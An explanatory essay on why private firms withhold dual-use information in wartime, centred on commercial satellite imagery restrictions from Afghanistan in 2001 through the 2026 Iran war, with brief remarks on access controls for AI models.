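# When private firms withhold dual-use information in wartime, and what it suggests for access to AI models

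## What voluntary withholding means and who can press for it

Private companies and journal editors sometimes withhold information that could help an enemy in wartime, although no law or order requires them to. In 1939 physicists argued over whether to withhold their papers on nuclear fission, and map, telecom and satellite companies have faced the same choice in the wars of the 2020s. On 4 April 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel were fighting with Iran, Planet Labs, a California company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, emailed its customers. It told them that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" over the region. That wording comes from CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Shakil (2026), reporting for Reuters on the day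 of the email, wrote that Planet was acting to comply with the request. Both descriptions are accurate, but the US government was also Planet's customer and licenses its satellites, so it is unclear how voluntary the withholding was.

Dual-use information is information with ordinary civilian uses that can also help someone attack or build weapons. An insurer can use a satellite image to assess flood damage, and a missile crew can use the same image to find parked aircraft. A live traffic map, a paper on a virus and an AI model that finds flaws in software are also dual-use. AI companies respond to this risk with capability access controls, which limit who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use.

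Voluntary withholding happens when a private holder of dual-use information delays, limits or refuses its release without a legal order to do so. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both an editor who acts from conscience and an executive who is afraid of losing a contract. This makes it easier to apply, because outsiders can usually find out whether an order existed but seldom what an executive feared. The definition also does not account for informal pressure, which is a government request, warning or hint that has no legal force but comes from a regulator or a large customer. Courts have their own tests for when such pressure becomes coercion, so a company's restraint can be voluntary under this definition even where a court would find that officials had coerced it.

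### From a house rule to a legal order

Cases of voluntary withholding differ in how much of the decision the company makes itself. A company makes nearly all of it when it follows its own standing rule. Vantor, an American satellite firm formerly called Maxar Technologies, announced that it may tighten access to its images in times of conflict. A spokesperson told CJR that the US government had made no explicit request and that the firm's policies had not changed for many years.

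A holder gives up a little more control when it talks to officials before deciding. Planet held discussions with experts inside and outside the government before it put a fourteen-day delay on images of Iran and the Gulf in March 2026. Journals have a more formal version, prepublication review, in which a government body or an expert committee sees a paper before it is published.

The government initiates the withholding when it makes a request, such as the one behind the April email. Planet still decided how to carry out the request, and said it would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

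A holder can also withhold information from others by selling one buyer exclusive access. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available tasking (the right to tell a satellite where to point) on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The company then had no capacity left to sell to others, so nobody had to forbid it to sell them pictures.

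A licence condition binds the holder before any crisis begins. Planet Labs described a Canadian example in its report to investors for the quarter to 30 April 2026. SPOT satellite images of a restricted area may go, within Canada, only to a government of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Any other recipient needs approval from Canada's foreign ministry, which alone decides which areas are restricted.

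The strongest form of pressure is a legal order. American satellite companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). These licences give the government shutter control, the power to limit what a company collects or distributes. Officials exercise it through a formal order called a limited-operations directive. According to CJR, the government had never formally invoked this power as of May 2026.

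Withholding is voluntary when it follows from a company's own rules, a consultation or a request. A contract is a borderline case because a company can refuse to sign it but must honour it once signed. Withholding required by licence conditions or legal orders is not voluntary, but these powers still affect voluntary decisions, because a request carries more weight when the official making it could issue an order instead.

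Officials also have reasons to prefer a request to an order. The 2020 revision of the American rules came with an assurance that restrictions would cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, while a request can cover any area for any length of time. The revision also exempted "Tier 1" systems, whose raw data foreign sources can substantially match, from limited-operations directives, according to the National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing*. The reasoning was that an order would do little good if foreigners could go on producing the same pictures. An official can still ask a Tier 1 operator to limit its operations.

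Placing a real case on the scale can be hard. Planet's email described a request to all imagery providers, but Vantor denied receiving an explicit one. Both accounts can be true if Washington approached the two firms differently, or if Vantor received a request that it did not consider explicit. Vantor may well have set its rule itself, but a company that works so closely with the US government can know what the government wants without being asked.

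### Who can press

The customer is the obvious candidate to press a firm to withhold information. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. In it, Ballinger argues that US government requests weigh heavily on satellite companies because the government is their largest customer. Planet Labs told its investors that a government might cut back its business with the company if it objected to the capture of certain sensitive imagery, and that it could end some contracts "for convenience", meaning without any fault on Planet's side.

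Planet's growth depends heavily on governments. Its quarterly revenue rose by $27.9 million over the year, to $94.2 million, and defence and intelligence customers supplied $24.7 million of the rise. Customers could also cancel about $90 million of its $906 million backlog of work. These figures include customers besides the US government, such as European ministries, so they overstate what Washington alone could take away.

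NOAA, the licensing authority, has separate leverage over a firm because it can decline to renew or amend the firm's licence. It can consult the Defense Department when it reviews licences, so the department may buy a firm's images and have a say in its licence while also wanting the images kept off the market.

Other governments also press firms to withhold information. In May 2024 Ukraine announced a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory that Russia might exploit. Businesses may apply pressure too. Planet warned investors that a large business that disliked what Planet's satellites recorded might push regulators to curtail Planet's operations. Among scientists the pressure can come from colleagues, as it did over fission in 1939, though colleagues have no contract to cancel or licence to revoke.

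### The forms restraint takes

A holder that decides to restrict information must still choose how. One method is delay, which changes only the release date and leaves the information intact. Planet's first measure, on 6 March 2026, was a four-day delay.

Blurring an image, or selling it at a lower resolution, keeps the date but removes detail. This hides objects the size of a truck, but much larger features remain visible. In May 2026, Reuters reporters used free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites, which are much less sharp than the best commercial images, to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island.

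With some products, the holder can remove one feature and leave the rest. A map company can switch off its live traffic display, which might reveal a column of vehicles, and still offer directions. Similarly, a journal might redact a study of a virus by publishing it without the genetic sequence.

Managed access means releasing information case by case, and only to approved users. Planet used the phrase in its April email, as The Wire's *Trump Asks Satellite Imaging Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Visuals* (2026) reported. Two months later its chief executive, Will Marshall, said that people had mischaracterised the policy. According to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026), Marshall told investors that core customers still received images of the region "straight away". The concern was publication, and media clients got images as needed where this raised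 no security problem. So the policy that the press had reported as a blackout barely affected core customers, though newsrooms had to ask for images. Managed access also depends on approved users not republishing what they receive, since one who does makes the image available to everyone.

The bluntest method is to refuse outright. In its October 2026 notice *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, the reseller Apollo Mapping told clients that over the previous six months they might have run into "no-go security zones" in the Middle East and in some places in Europe and North America, where it could not deliver high-resolution images or elevation models (maps of ground height). The zones had since shrunk considerably. Apollo attributed them to the conflict with Iran but named no agency or order, so clients could not tell whether the refusal came from a company's rule, a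 request or a legal command.

### Information that spoils and information that keeps

Which method works depends heavily on how fast the information goes out of date. Suppose a satellite company takes two pictures of an airfield on the same morning and delays the release of both by fourteen days. One shows six aircraft that will leave within two days, so an enemy who buys it learns only where some aircraft used to be. The other shows fuel tanks that will stand there for ten years, so the delay removes fourteen days out of roughly 3,650, less than half of one per cent of the picture's useful life. In general, if information stays useful for L days, a delay of D days removes the fraction D/L of its value to the enemy, and removes all of it once D reaches L.

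One picture of the aircraft is out of date in two days, but a year of delayed pictures may show that they park in the same spot every week, and that information stays useful for much longer.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, applied much the same reasoning to Planet. He told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and doubted that the indefinite hold did. But images lose their value to honest users just as quickly. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public images and video, said that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the parties still dispute what happened. A two-week delay, which would keep a missile crew from using the images for targeting, is more than four times as long as that window.

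Delaying the release of knowledge about how to make something, such as a weapon design, helps only if the delay lasts as long as the danger. A two-week delay achieves almost nothing, and a delay until the end of a war is a refusal for as long as the war lasts. The holder also can't undo a release. An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stays in circulation whatever its maker later decides.

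In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He noted that the hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea and can work out the details. The distinction affects the choice of method, because redaction can remove a sequence from a paper but can do little about an idea that the title gives away.

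Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so the term identifies a risk but doesn't determine whether anyone should withhold the information.

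### Three questions for every case

To compare a physics editor in 1940 with a satellite executive in 2026, it helps to ask the same questions about both. One is who decided to withhold the information. The answer should say where the decision falls on a scale from the holder's own rule to a legal order, and who acted first. The evidence often comes from the holder of the information, who may have reasons to overstate or understate the government's role.

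Another question is how long the restraint lasted, and whether anyone set an end date at the start. Planet's restraint went from four days to fourteen to indefinite in under a month. Militarnyi reported that the company had restored part of the access by late November 2026.

The hardest question is whether the information stayed out of the wrong hands. A company can keep its promise and still fail here if another supplier, often a foreign one, sells much the same thing. A single hold-out, a holder of the information who declines to join the restraint, can have the same effect by publishing what the others withhold. Closing a source is also weak evidence of success if the enemy never relied on it. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American satellite company, and Iran had satellite data of its own.

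## Satellite images before 2026: the licence law and the first restrictions

Anyone who operates an imaging satellite from the United States needs a US licence, as do Americans who operate one from abroad. The requirement goes back to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising private activity in space. Congress took up that duty for imaging satellites in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, when no private ones existed. The Act let the Secretary of Commerce issue licences, and the Secretary delegated the work to NOAA.

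For years officials protected secrets by writing conditions into each licence, such as a cap on how sharp a company's images could be. Several departments agreed on these conditions without public comment. This worked while American firms had few foreign competitors, but by 2020 they had many. More than 250 foreign systems had started up or reached the planning stage since 2006, according to an estimate in the notice that put the present rules into the Code of Federal Regulations. One condition barred American companies from selling radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. The cap cost American firms sales without keeping sharp radar images off the market.

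### Three tiers

Under the 2020 rules, officials sort satellites by who else supplies the same data, and no longer by how dangerous their pictures might be. Tier 1 satellites produce much the same data as buyers can already get from suppliers outside the American licensing system, most of them foreign. For Tier 2 satellites, only other American licensees supply such data, and for Tier 3 satellites, nobody else does.

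Officials compare what each satellite can collect, whatever its owner plans to sell. A satellite that can take one-metre pictures counts as a one-metre satellite even if the company means to sell only five-metre ones. The rival data must be a market substitute, judged on factors such as sharpness, the bands of light recorded and how often the satellite passes overhead. Buyers must also be able to get the data readily and consistently, so images from a foreign army's spy satellite do not count, but images that a foreign government releases free to the public do.

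Only operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must obey a limited-operations directive, because only in those tiers can an order to American licensees cut off the world's commercial supply. Tier 3 operators may also face extra conditions, because the military has not had time to work out how to protect itself from a new kind of image. These conditions last one year, and officials can extend them twice, for a year each time. Any longer extension must be requested by the Secretary of Defense or State personally. Commerce cannot refuse a licence on the grounds that a satellite's abilities pose a risk.

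A company can move to a lower tier after its satellite is launched. The 2020 notice gives the example of a company whose satellite records short-wave infrared, which is light invisible to the eye, at a resolution of ten metres. If only American firms sell such data, the company is in Tier 2. Once a foreign firm offers much the same data, the company drops to Tier 1 and no longer has to obey directives. If the foreign firm then goes out of business, the American company stays in Tier 1. A company moves to a higher tier only if it requests a licence change that would put it there, and it can withdraw the request when it learns the consequences.

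The government therefore loses some of its shutter control whenever a foreign competitor catches up, and does not get it back when one fails. Officials knew this. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), one measure of success people mentioned in 2020 was having as many Tier 2 licences as possible. Tier 2 satellites are better than anything foreign competitors sell, and remain subject to shutter control.

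### Who can order a limit

Commerce sends the directive, but another department makes the decision. The Secretary of Defense decides when the concern is national security, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State decides when the concern is foreign policy or an international obligation. Neither may delegate the decision, and each must describe the interest at risk. If the Secretary of Commerce thinks the limits are wrong, Commerce must still impose them while it objects. Disputes that the departments cannot settle go to the president.

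A directive can impose limits milder than a blackout. The interagency memorandum reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations lists delays, reduced quality, a narrower field of view and encryption among the options. Operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must be ready to comply at all times. They have to name a contact person and be able to encrypt their data as soon as an order arrives.

### The limit on images of Israel

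A separate restriction on images of Israel binds every licensee, including those in Tier 1. It comes from the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 1997. The amendment, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), lets an agency license images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources.

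NOAA set the resolution limit for images of Israel at two metres in 1998 and applied it to every type of instrument, Brothers told the agency's advisers in *Satellite Imagery with Respect to Israel* (2020). The limit stayed in place until July 2020, when Commerce found that foreign companies were selling images of Israel at 0.4 metres and lowered it to match, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. A car four metres long and two metres wide fills two pixels at the old limit and fifty at the new one.

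Like the tiers, the Israel limit bases what Americans may sell on what foreigners sell. But it has no end date, and the government can keep it in force without citing a present danger. Free images from a foreign government do not loosen it, because the law refers only to "commercial sources". In August 2023 NOAA lifted other limits on resolution but kept this one, as Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

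### A power no court has tested

According to CJR, the government has never formally invoked shutter control, so no court has had a directive to rule on. The Radio-Television News Directors Association, which represents broadcast journalists, had said it would sue the first time officials used the power. The First Amendment to the American constitution protects speech and the press, and courts almost never allow prior restraint, in which officials stop a publication before it appears.

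Barbara Cochran, the association's president, made this argument in Via Satellite's *Remote Sensing Regulations Raise Concerns Among Industry Players*, published when an earlier version of the rules came out in August 2000. She said a court can forbid a publication only after seeing evidence and making a ruling, whereas the rules left the decision to the executive branch alone and set a much lower threshold. Companies also complained that the rules did not spell out what would count as a threat, so a firm could not tell investors when, or for how long, it might have to stop selling.

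CJR describes the power as largely safe from such a challenge because the order goes to a satellite company, not a news publisher. The company also accepted the condition when it took its licence. But a newsroom that cannot buy a picture cannot print it, whoever received the order. A court would have to decide whether the order restricts the company's trade or the public's access to news, and it could rule either way.

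That risk is probably one reason officials have not used the power. Another is the effort, since a cabinet secretary must decide to issue a directive and give a reason for it. Officials have had easier ways to get much the same result, and they had an early chance to use one during the war in Afghanistan.

### Afghanistan, 2001: buying the pictures

When American bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take pictures with one-metre detail. Its owner, Space Imaging of Colorado, had sold its pictures to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 apiece, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to everything Ikonos recorded over the region, and the company agreed not to sell, share or release the images to anyone else. AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery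 Aids Afghanistan Operations* reported that the deal also covered images taken since 11 September.

The agency paid $20 per square kilometre and had to order at least 10,000 square kilometres a month, about 1.5 per cent of Afghanistan. *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson, 2001) also reports a fee of $1.9 million a month for exclusivity, which would bring the monthly minimum to $2.1 million. AFCEA gives $1.9 million as the value of the contract and does not call it monthly. On Patterson's figures, at least nine-tenths of the minimum payment was for exclusivity.

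The Pentagon also had its own uses for the images. Its spy satellites took far better pictures, but those were secret. It could share commercial images with allies and aid organisations without revealing what the spy satellites could do, and pilots could rehearse missions on simulators built from the commercial images. Ken McClellan, a Pentagon spokesman, said one reason for the contract was to ensure access to the images. He also said that whatever news organisations showed might reach the Taliban, and complained that many journalists "thought it was about them".

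Accounts also differ on who proposed the deal. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that the company had opened the talks. He said the two sides had been discussing a volume discount since August, and that by 1 October the company could see that the agency was buying huge amounts. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* relays a different account from the Guardian journalist Duncan Campbell. He wrote that officials appeared to have made the decision on 10 October, soon after news organisations had tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians, and to have backdated the contract. Both accounts may be partly true, since the company could have offered a bulk deal for commercial reasons and officials could have added exclusivity after the Daruta bombing.

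The contract let the government avoid a court fight. UPI (2001) called it "checkbook shutter control" and reported that the government would have found a formal order hard to defend against a claim of prior restraint. A newspaper could hardly sue over a sale that the seller had agreed to, and the government, as a customer rather than a regulator, didn't have to name the interest at risk. Nieman Reports compares the contract to preclusive buying in the Second World War, when the Allies bought up tungsten to keep it from Nazi Germany. Critics such as Reporters Without Borders called it censorship in disguise.

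The purchase worked partly because other suppliers held back too. The French government barred the French company Spot Image from selling images of Afghanistan, FlightGlobal reported. That left ImageSat, a firm partly owned by the Israeli state, which sold images at a resolution of about 2.5 to 3 metres about two weeks after taking them. The 2020 rules treat foreign supply as beyond American control, which is legally correct, but in 2001 an allied government blocked sales by its own supplier.

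The contract did not cover older pictures. The Pentagon had released video of what looked like a successful strike on military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos image from eighteen months before the strike that showed the same aircraft in the same places. The planes were derelict cargo planes. Reporters could not check new pictures this way unless the Pentagon agreed to release them.

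The agency renewed the contract once, on 5 November, and let it lapse on 5 December. Spacetoday's *News briefs* (2002) reported that it decided not to renew only in January 2002, because "the situation had changed". By then the monopoly was also ending, because a rival firm, DigitalGlobe, had launched its QuickBird satellite on 18 October. QuickBird took sharper pictures than Ikonos and was due to start service in mid-January. The Pentagon would have needed a second contract to keep one-metre pictures off the market any longer. The sources disagree about how long the agency would control the images already taken. UPI reported that it would hold them until at least 5 January 2002, while Patterson wrote that the monopoly on them had no end.

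### Gaza, 2023: limits nobody announced

On 19 October 2023, twelve days after the Hamas attack, the New York Times published satellite images that showed Israeli tank positions in northern Gaza. The level of detail worried American security officials, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023). From 22 October, subscribers could no longer get Planet's sharpest images of Gaza, at 50-centimetre resolution, through its platform. Between 30 October and 1 November, the company supplied no low- or medium-resolution images of northern Gaza either. Some subscribers saw solid blocks of colour in place of Gaza.

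Planet still shared some images with interested news outlets through an online folder, usually after a delay. Pictures it took on 1 November appeared in newspapers from 3 November. Maxar, the other main American supplier, also released its images late, and Europe's Airbus shared none. A two-day delay might protect a moving tank column but would do little to hide a headquarters.

Planet did not mention any of this in its explanation. A spokesperson said that images had to pass quality checks before publication and that the company's procedures were standard and not specific to the region. However, Planet had told some subscribers that it might modify archive images during active conflicts. The Israel limit cannot explain the missing pictures, because Planet's sharpest images were already coarser than the 0.4 metres the law allowed.

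Semafor reported no order or explicit request. It found that people inside several satellite companies were unsure how much to release, and that the firms were trying to satisfy newsrooms without upsetting the federal government, a major client. This suggests the companies made the decision themselves, under informal pressure that nobody has documented in detail. The restriction began obscurely and ended without a public end date. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR in 2026 that such limits were "business as usual" and that the only change was that the public now knew about them.

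The limits on images of Gaza made reporting harder but did not stop it. In early November the New York Times traced Israeli troop movements with free, lower-resolution images from Europe's Copernicus satellites, images that an enemy could also have obtained.

### Ukraine, 2024: a government asks for help

Ukraine had no authority over the companies that photographed it. Under American licences, a government can ask for the raw data that a satellite collects over its territory, and the company must offer it on reasonable terms, but the government cannot stop sales to anyone else.

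The Ukrainian defence ministry suspected that Russia was buying satellite images through shell companies. UkrAgroConsult's *Defense Ministry wants to restrict satellite imagery over Ukraine* reported that the ministry had counted more than a hundred "coincidences" since the full-scale invasion, in which a satellite photographed a place, Russian forces shelled it, and the satellite returned to photograph the damage. The pattern is suggestive, but the count does not include places that were photographed on request and not attacked afterwards. The more of those there were, the weaker the evidence. Basmat wrote in *Defense Ministry working to limit satellite imaging of Ukrainian territory* that it was unclear whether Russia had bought any images this way.

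On 1 May 2024 the ministry announced that it had met the leaders of a large satellite company to discuss limits on imaging Ukraine under martial law. In the statement carried by Ukrainian News' *Defense Ministry will cooperate with satellite company*, it thanked its partners for their "readiness to sign" a memorandum and described talks with a single company. It withheld the company's name for security reasons but called it the only one that photographs the whole planet every day at a resolution of three to five metres, which fits Planet. Basmat, like CJR two years later, went further and described a signed memorandum with several companies.

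The ministry was also a customer of the firm and planned to extend its contract. Ukraine therefore had something to offer in return, as Washington did in 2001, but it asked for a limit on other buyers instead of trying to buy all the images itself. Finland's ICEYE, which flies radar satellites, later signed its own memorandum guaranteeing that images of Ukraine would never reach hostile countries or organisations, according to Babel's *Satellite company ICEYE and the Ministry of Defense of Ukraine*.

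The ministry set no end date beyond the link to martial law. It also did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unnamed company delayed images, refused some buyers or only checked them more carefully. Checking buyers would be the obvious way to stop shell companies from buying images, but it could not stop a seller willing to deal with Russia. A week before the ministry's announcement, Bloomberg reported that the European Union was considering sanctions on Chinese and Hong Kong firms accused of supplying Russia with satellite images.

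### Ukraine, 2025: the customer switches off an ally

Ten months later, in early March 2025, the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Kyiv, and Ukraine lost images that it relied on. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to the Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery programme, through which the American government shares commercial images that it has paid for. The notices to users gave the reason as an "administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025).

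Maxar said that the decision was the government's and that each customer decides how to use and share the data it buys, Arab News reported. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the agency that bought the Ikonos images, confirmed that it had suspended access under the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. The government made the decision, but it limited only its own programme and sent no order under Maxar's licence, so this was neither voluntary withholding by a company nor shutter control. Ukrainians could still buy images from Maxar, according to dev.ua's *Maxar restores free access to its satellite imagery to Ukraine* (2025).

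The suspension put pressure on an ally to negotiate, and nobody claimed that the images were dangerous in Ukrainian hands. American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah on 11 March, and the United States resumed its help after Ukraine accepted a proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire. Users began to get their access back the next day, five days after Maxar had confirmed the cut, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

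CJR reported that after the five-day suspension, companies such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) saw more interest from other governments that wanted satellites and data streams under their own control.

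## Satellite images of the Iran war in 2026

In March 2025 Washington cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images that the American government had paid for. A year later American officials wanted to limit images that private companies owned and any customer could buy. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. Newsrooms used satellite images to check each side's claims about the damage. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike, CNN showed a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The next day the New York Times published a first survey of damage at American sites across the Gulf. Much of the imagery behind such reports came from Planet, according to CJR.

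### From four days to no end date

On 6 March, Planet told its customers that it would delay new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Customers normally got them almost at once, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). The delay did not cover Iran, so for a few days customers could see almost at once what American and Israeli bombs had done there, but waited four days to see what Iranian drones had done in Kuwait or Bahrain. Some pictures of Iran may also have been withheld. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East* relays an account from The Economist of a researcher who found on 6 March that pictures of the Iranian coast he had viewed the day before were gone.

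In a notice dated 9 March, Planet lengthened the delay to fourteen days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. The limits also covered areas far from the fighting. Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* that Planet's newest available images of a zone from Egypt to the Gulf, including Turkey and Djibouti, dated from 6 March. Planet had earlier delayed images of Gaza by thirty days during the war there.

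The indefinite hold of 4 April applied to pictures taken from 9 March onward, and Shakil reported that Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended. It therefore covered pictures from 9 to 21 March, which were already due for release by 4 April under Planet's fourteen-day rule of the previous month. Customers who had already downloaded any of these pictures could keep them.

Other American suppliers also tightened access, with less publicity. Vantor limited who could order new images, or buy existing ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating or that an enemy was targeting. Satellogic put Iran on a list of areas where it checked buyers more closely and restricted general sales, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. The radar imaging companies Capella Space, ICEYE US and Umbra did not answer questions about their policies.

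Planet's chief executive told investors in June that core customers were still getting images of the region immediately, despite the limits. AFP's report on the first delay mentions no exemption for governments.

In early July Planet reopened part of its archive. Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, put the release at about 250,000 images going back to 9 March. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the images cover nearly 800 sites in Iran. The oldest images had been generally unavailable for about 117 days. The trade publication SatNews described the change as a rollback across the Middle East, but the BBC reported that limits remained on most of the region, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

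The European Union, which runs its own satellites, imposed delays during the same months.

| Start | Who | Area | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, without Iran | 96-hour delay |
| 9 March | Planet | the same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | 14-day delay |
| 28 March | European Union | eastern Mediterranean, Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 24-hour delay, not announced |
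| 4 April | Planet | Iran and the surrounding conflict region | indefinite hold, back to 9 March |
| early July | Planet | nearly 800 sites in Iran | hold lifted |
| 15 July | European Union | part of the Gulf of Oman | 24-hour delay |

### July to December

The United States resumed its attacks on 7 July, as Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* reported, only days after Planet had reopened the archive. On 28 August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still named Iran and Gaza as places that journalists could not properly see. So the July release had probably given them images from the spring but no reliable supply of new ones.

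Access to satellite images then loosened unevenly. By 1 October Bellingcat, which investigates with public images and data, had Planet pictures of Gaza from September. Godin (2026), in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, used them to show that Israeli forces had kept demolishing buildings in Rafah since February, the date of the newest images then on Google's maps. Reuters also distributed a Planet picture of a Saudi airport from 18 September. Both fit the case-by-case release that Planet had promised in April. When its no-delivery zones shrank that autumn, the reseller Apollo Mapping linked the change to falling tension between the United States and Iran.

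The limits remained at the end of the year. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times opinion video of 11 November, which described limits over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still listed Gaza and southern Lebanon among the areas that Planet was restricting at Washington's request. Two days later, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the companies were still limiting access. None of these accounts gives the exact boundaries. By December, a newsroom with a contract and a good reason could often get an image, but a customer with neither might not.

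### Whose decision it was

In March, a Planet spokesperson said the company's restriction of Middle East imagery was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government" and added, "It is Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. This does not rule out an informal request. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) cited three people in the industry who said American officials had quietly urged firms to limit public access to images of the region without ordering them to. Planet again called its decision independent, but neither its spokesperson nor Vantor's addressed whether officials had urged the firms to act.

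In April Planet changed its account and told customers that the government had asked for the hold. The two statements could both be true, since the company may have chosen the March delays after talking to officials and then accepted a firmer request for a longer hold. But the industry sources were describing the period before the April email, so informal pressure probably came before that request. In its March notice, Planet told customers only that it had consulted "experts inside and outside of government".

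On the day of Planet's email, Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but by May it denied only "explicit" requests. The government may also have had less to ask of Vantor, because the company had never released pictures of American or allied bases to news outlets.

Even so, Vantor changed its standing policy during the war. Its News Bureau programme gives images to the media for free. In March, Vantor said it would not delay images of Iran and other parts of the Middle East for journalists in the programme. It later told Breaking Defense that it was slowing the distribution of News Bureau images of the Persian Gulf. CJR found that Vantor's occasional releases of Gulf images had stopped within days of a blog post in which a Vantor executive praised widely available imagery for making events hard to obscure. The images it did release mostly showed damage to Iranian sites.

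The government has not given its own account of the request. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters, NOAA declined to comment, and the White House's National Security Council did not respond to CJR. The public therefore knows about the request only from the companies and from unnamed people in the industry, who have contracts to protect.

Both large firms sell to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. The three radar companies that would not discuss their policies also hold contracts with the reconnaissance office. Planet's defence and intelligence business, the source of most of its recent growth, expanded by more than half in 2025. Vantor is privately owned and, unlike Planet, does not publish quarterly accounts.

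The American government had taken the opposite approach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it bought commercial images to share with Kyiv and encouraged companies to publish pictures of Russian forces. In April of that year David Gauthier, then head of commercial operations at the geospatial agency, predicted that a crisis in the Middle East would strain this partnership and said it "could be very messy".

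On 1 April 2026, three days before Planet's email, General Chance Saltzman, who leads the US Space Force, said that commercial imagery had made wartime operations increasingly impossible to hide and called this "just the way it is". He wanted commanders to practise fighting an enemy who has such images, which they had seldom done in war games.

### How long a delay protects a base

The security case for some delay is strong. Iran already knew the locations of the bases it was attacking with drones and missiles, but fresh images could show its planners where aircraft and radars stood that day and whether the previous strike had hit. Refusing to sell to Iran would not keep the images from it, because any subscriber could pass them on. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran might be getting commercial images through America's adversaries. Delaying images for all general customers addresses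 this problem better than checking buyers, because the images are out of date whoever ends up with them.

Sam Lair objected that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that an indefinite hold adds little. He is right about aircraft, which move, but his objection is weaker for damage that takes months to repair. If a strike destroys a radar on 10 March and the radar is still in ruins when a picture reaches Iran on 24 March, the gap in American warning probably still exists, and Iran can plan around it. A careful official could therefore have asked for a delay of more than fourteen days for images of the bases.

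That reasoning does not apply to Iran's own territory. Iranian officers could inspect the craters at Isfahan without a satellite, yet the hold kept pictures of nearly 800 Iranian sites from the public for months. Fresh images might have shown Iran which of its hidden launchers were visible from above, but it would hardly have needed them to learn which buildings had been hit. It is difficult to see how a weeks-old picture of a wrecked Iranian dockyard could have endangered American troops.

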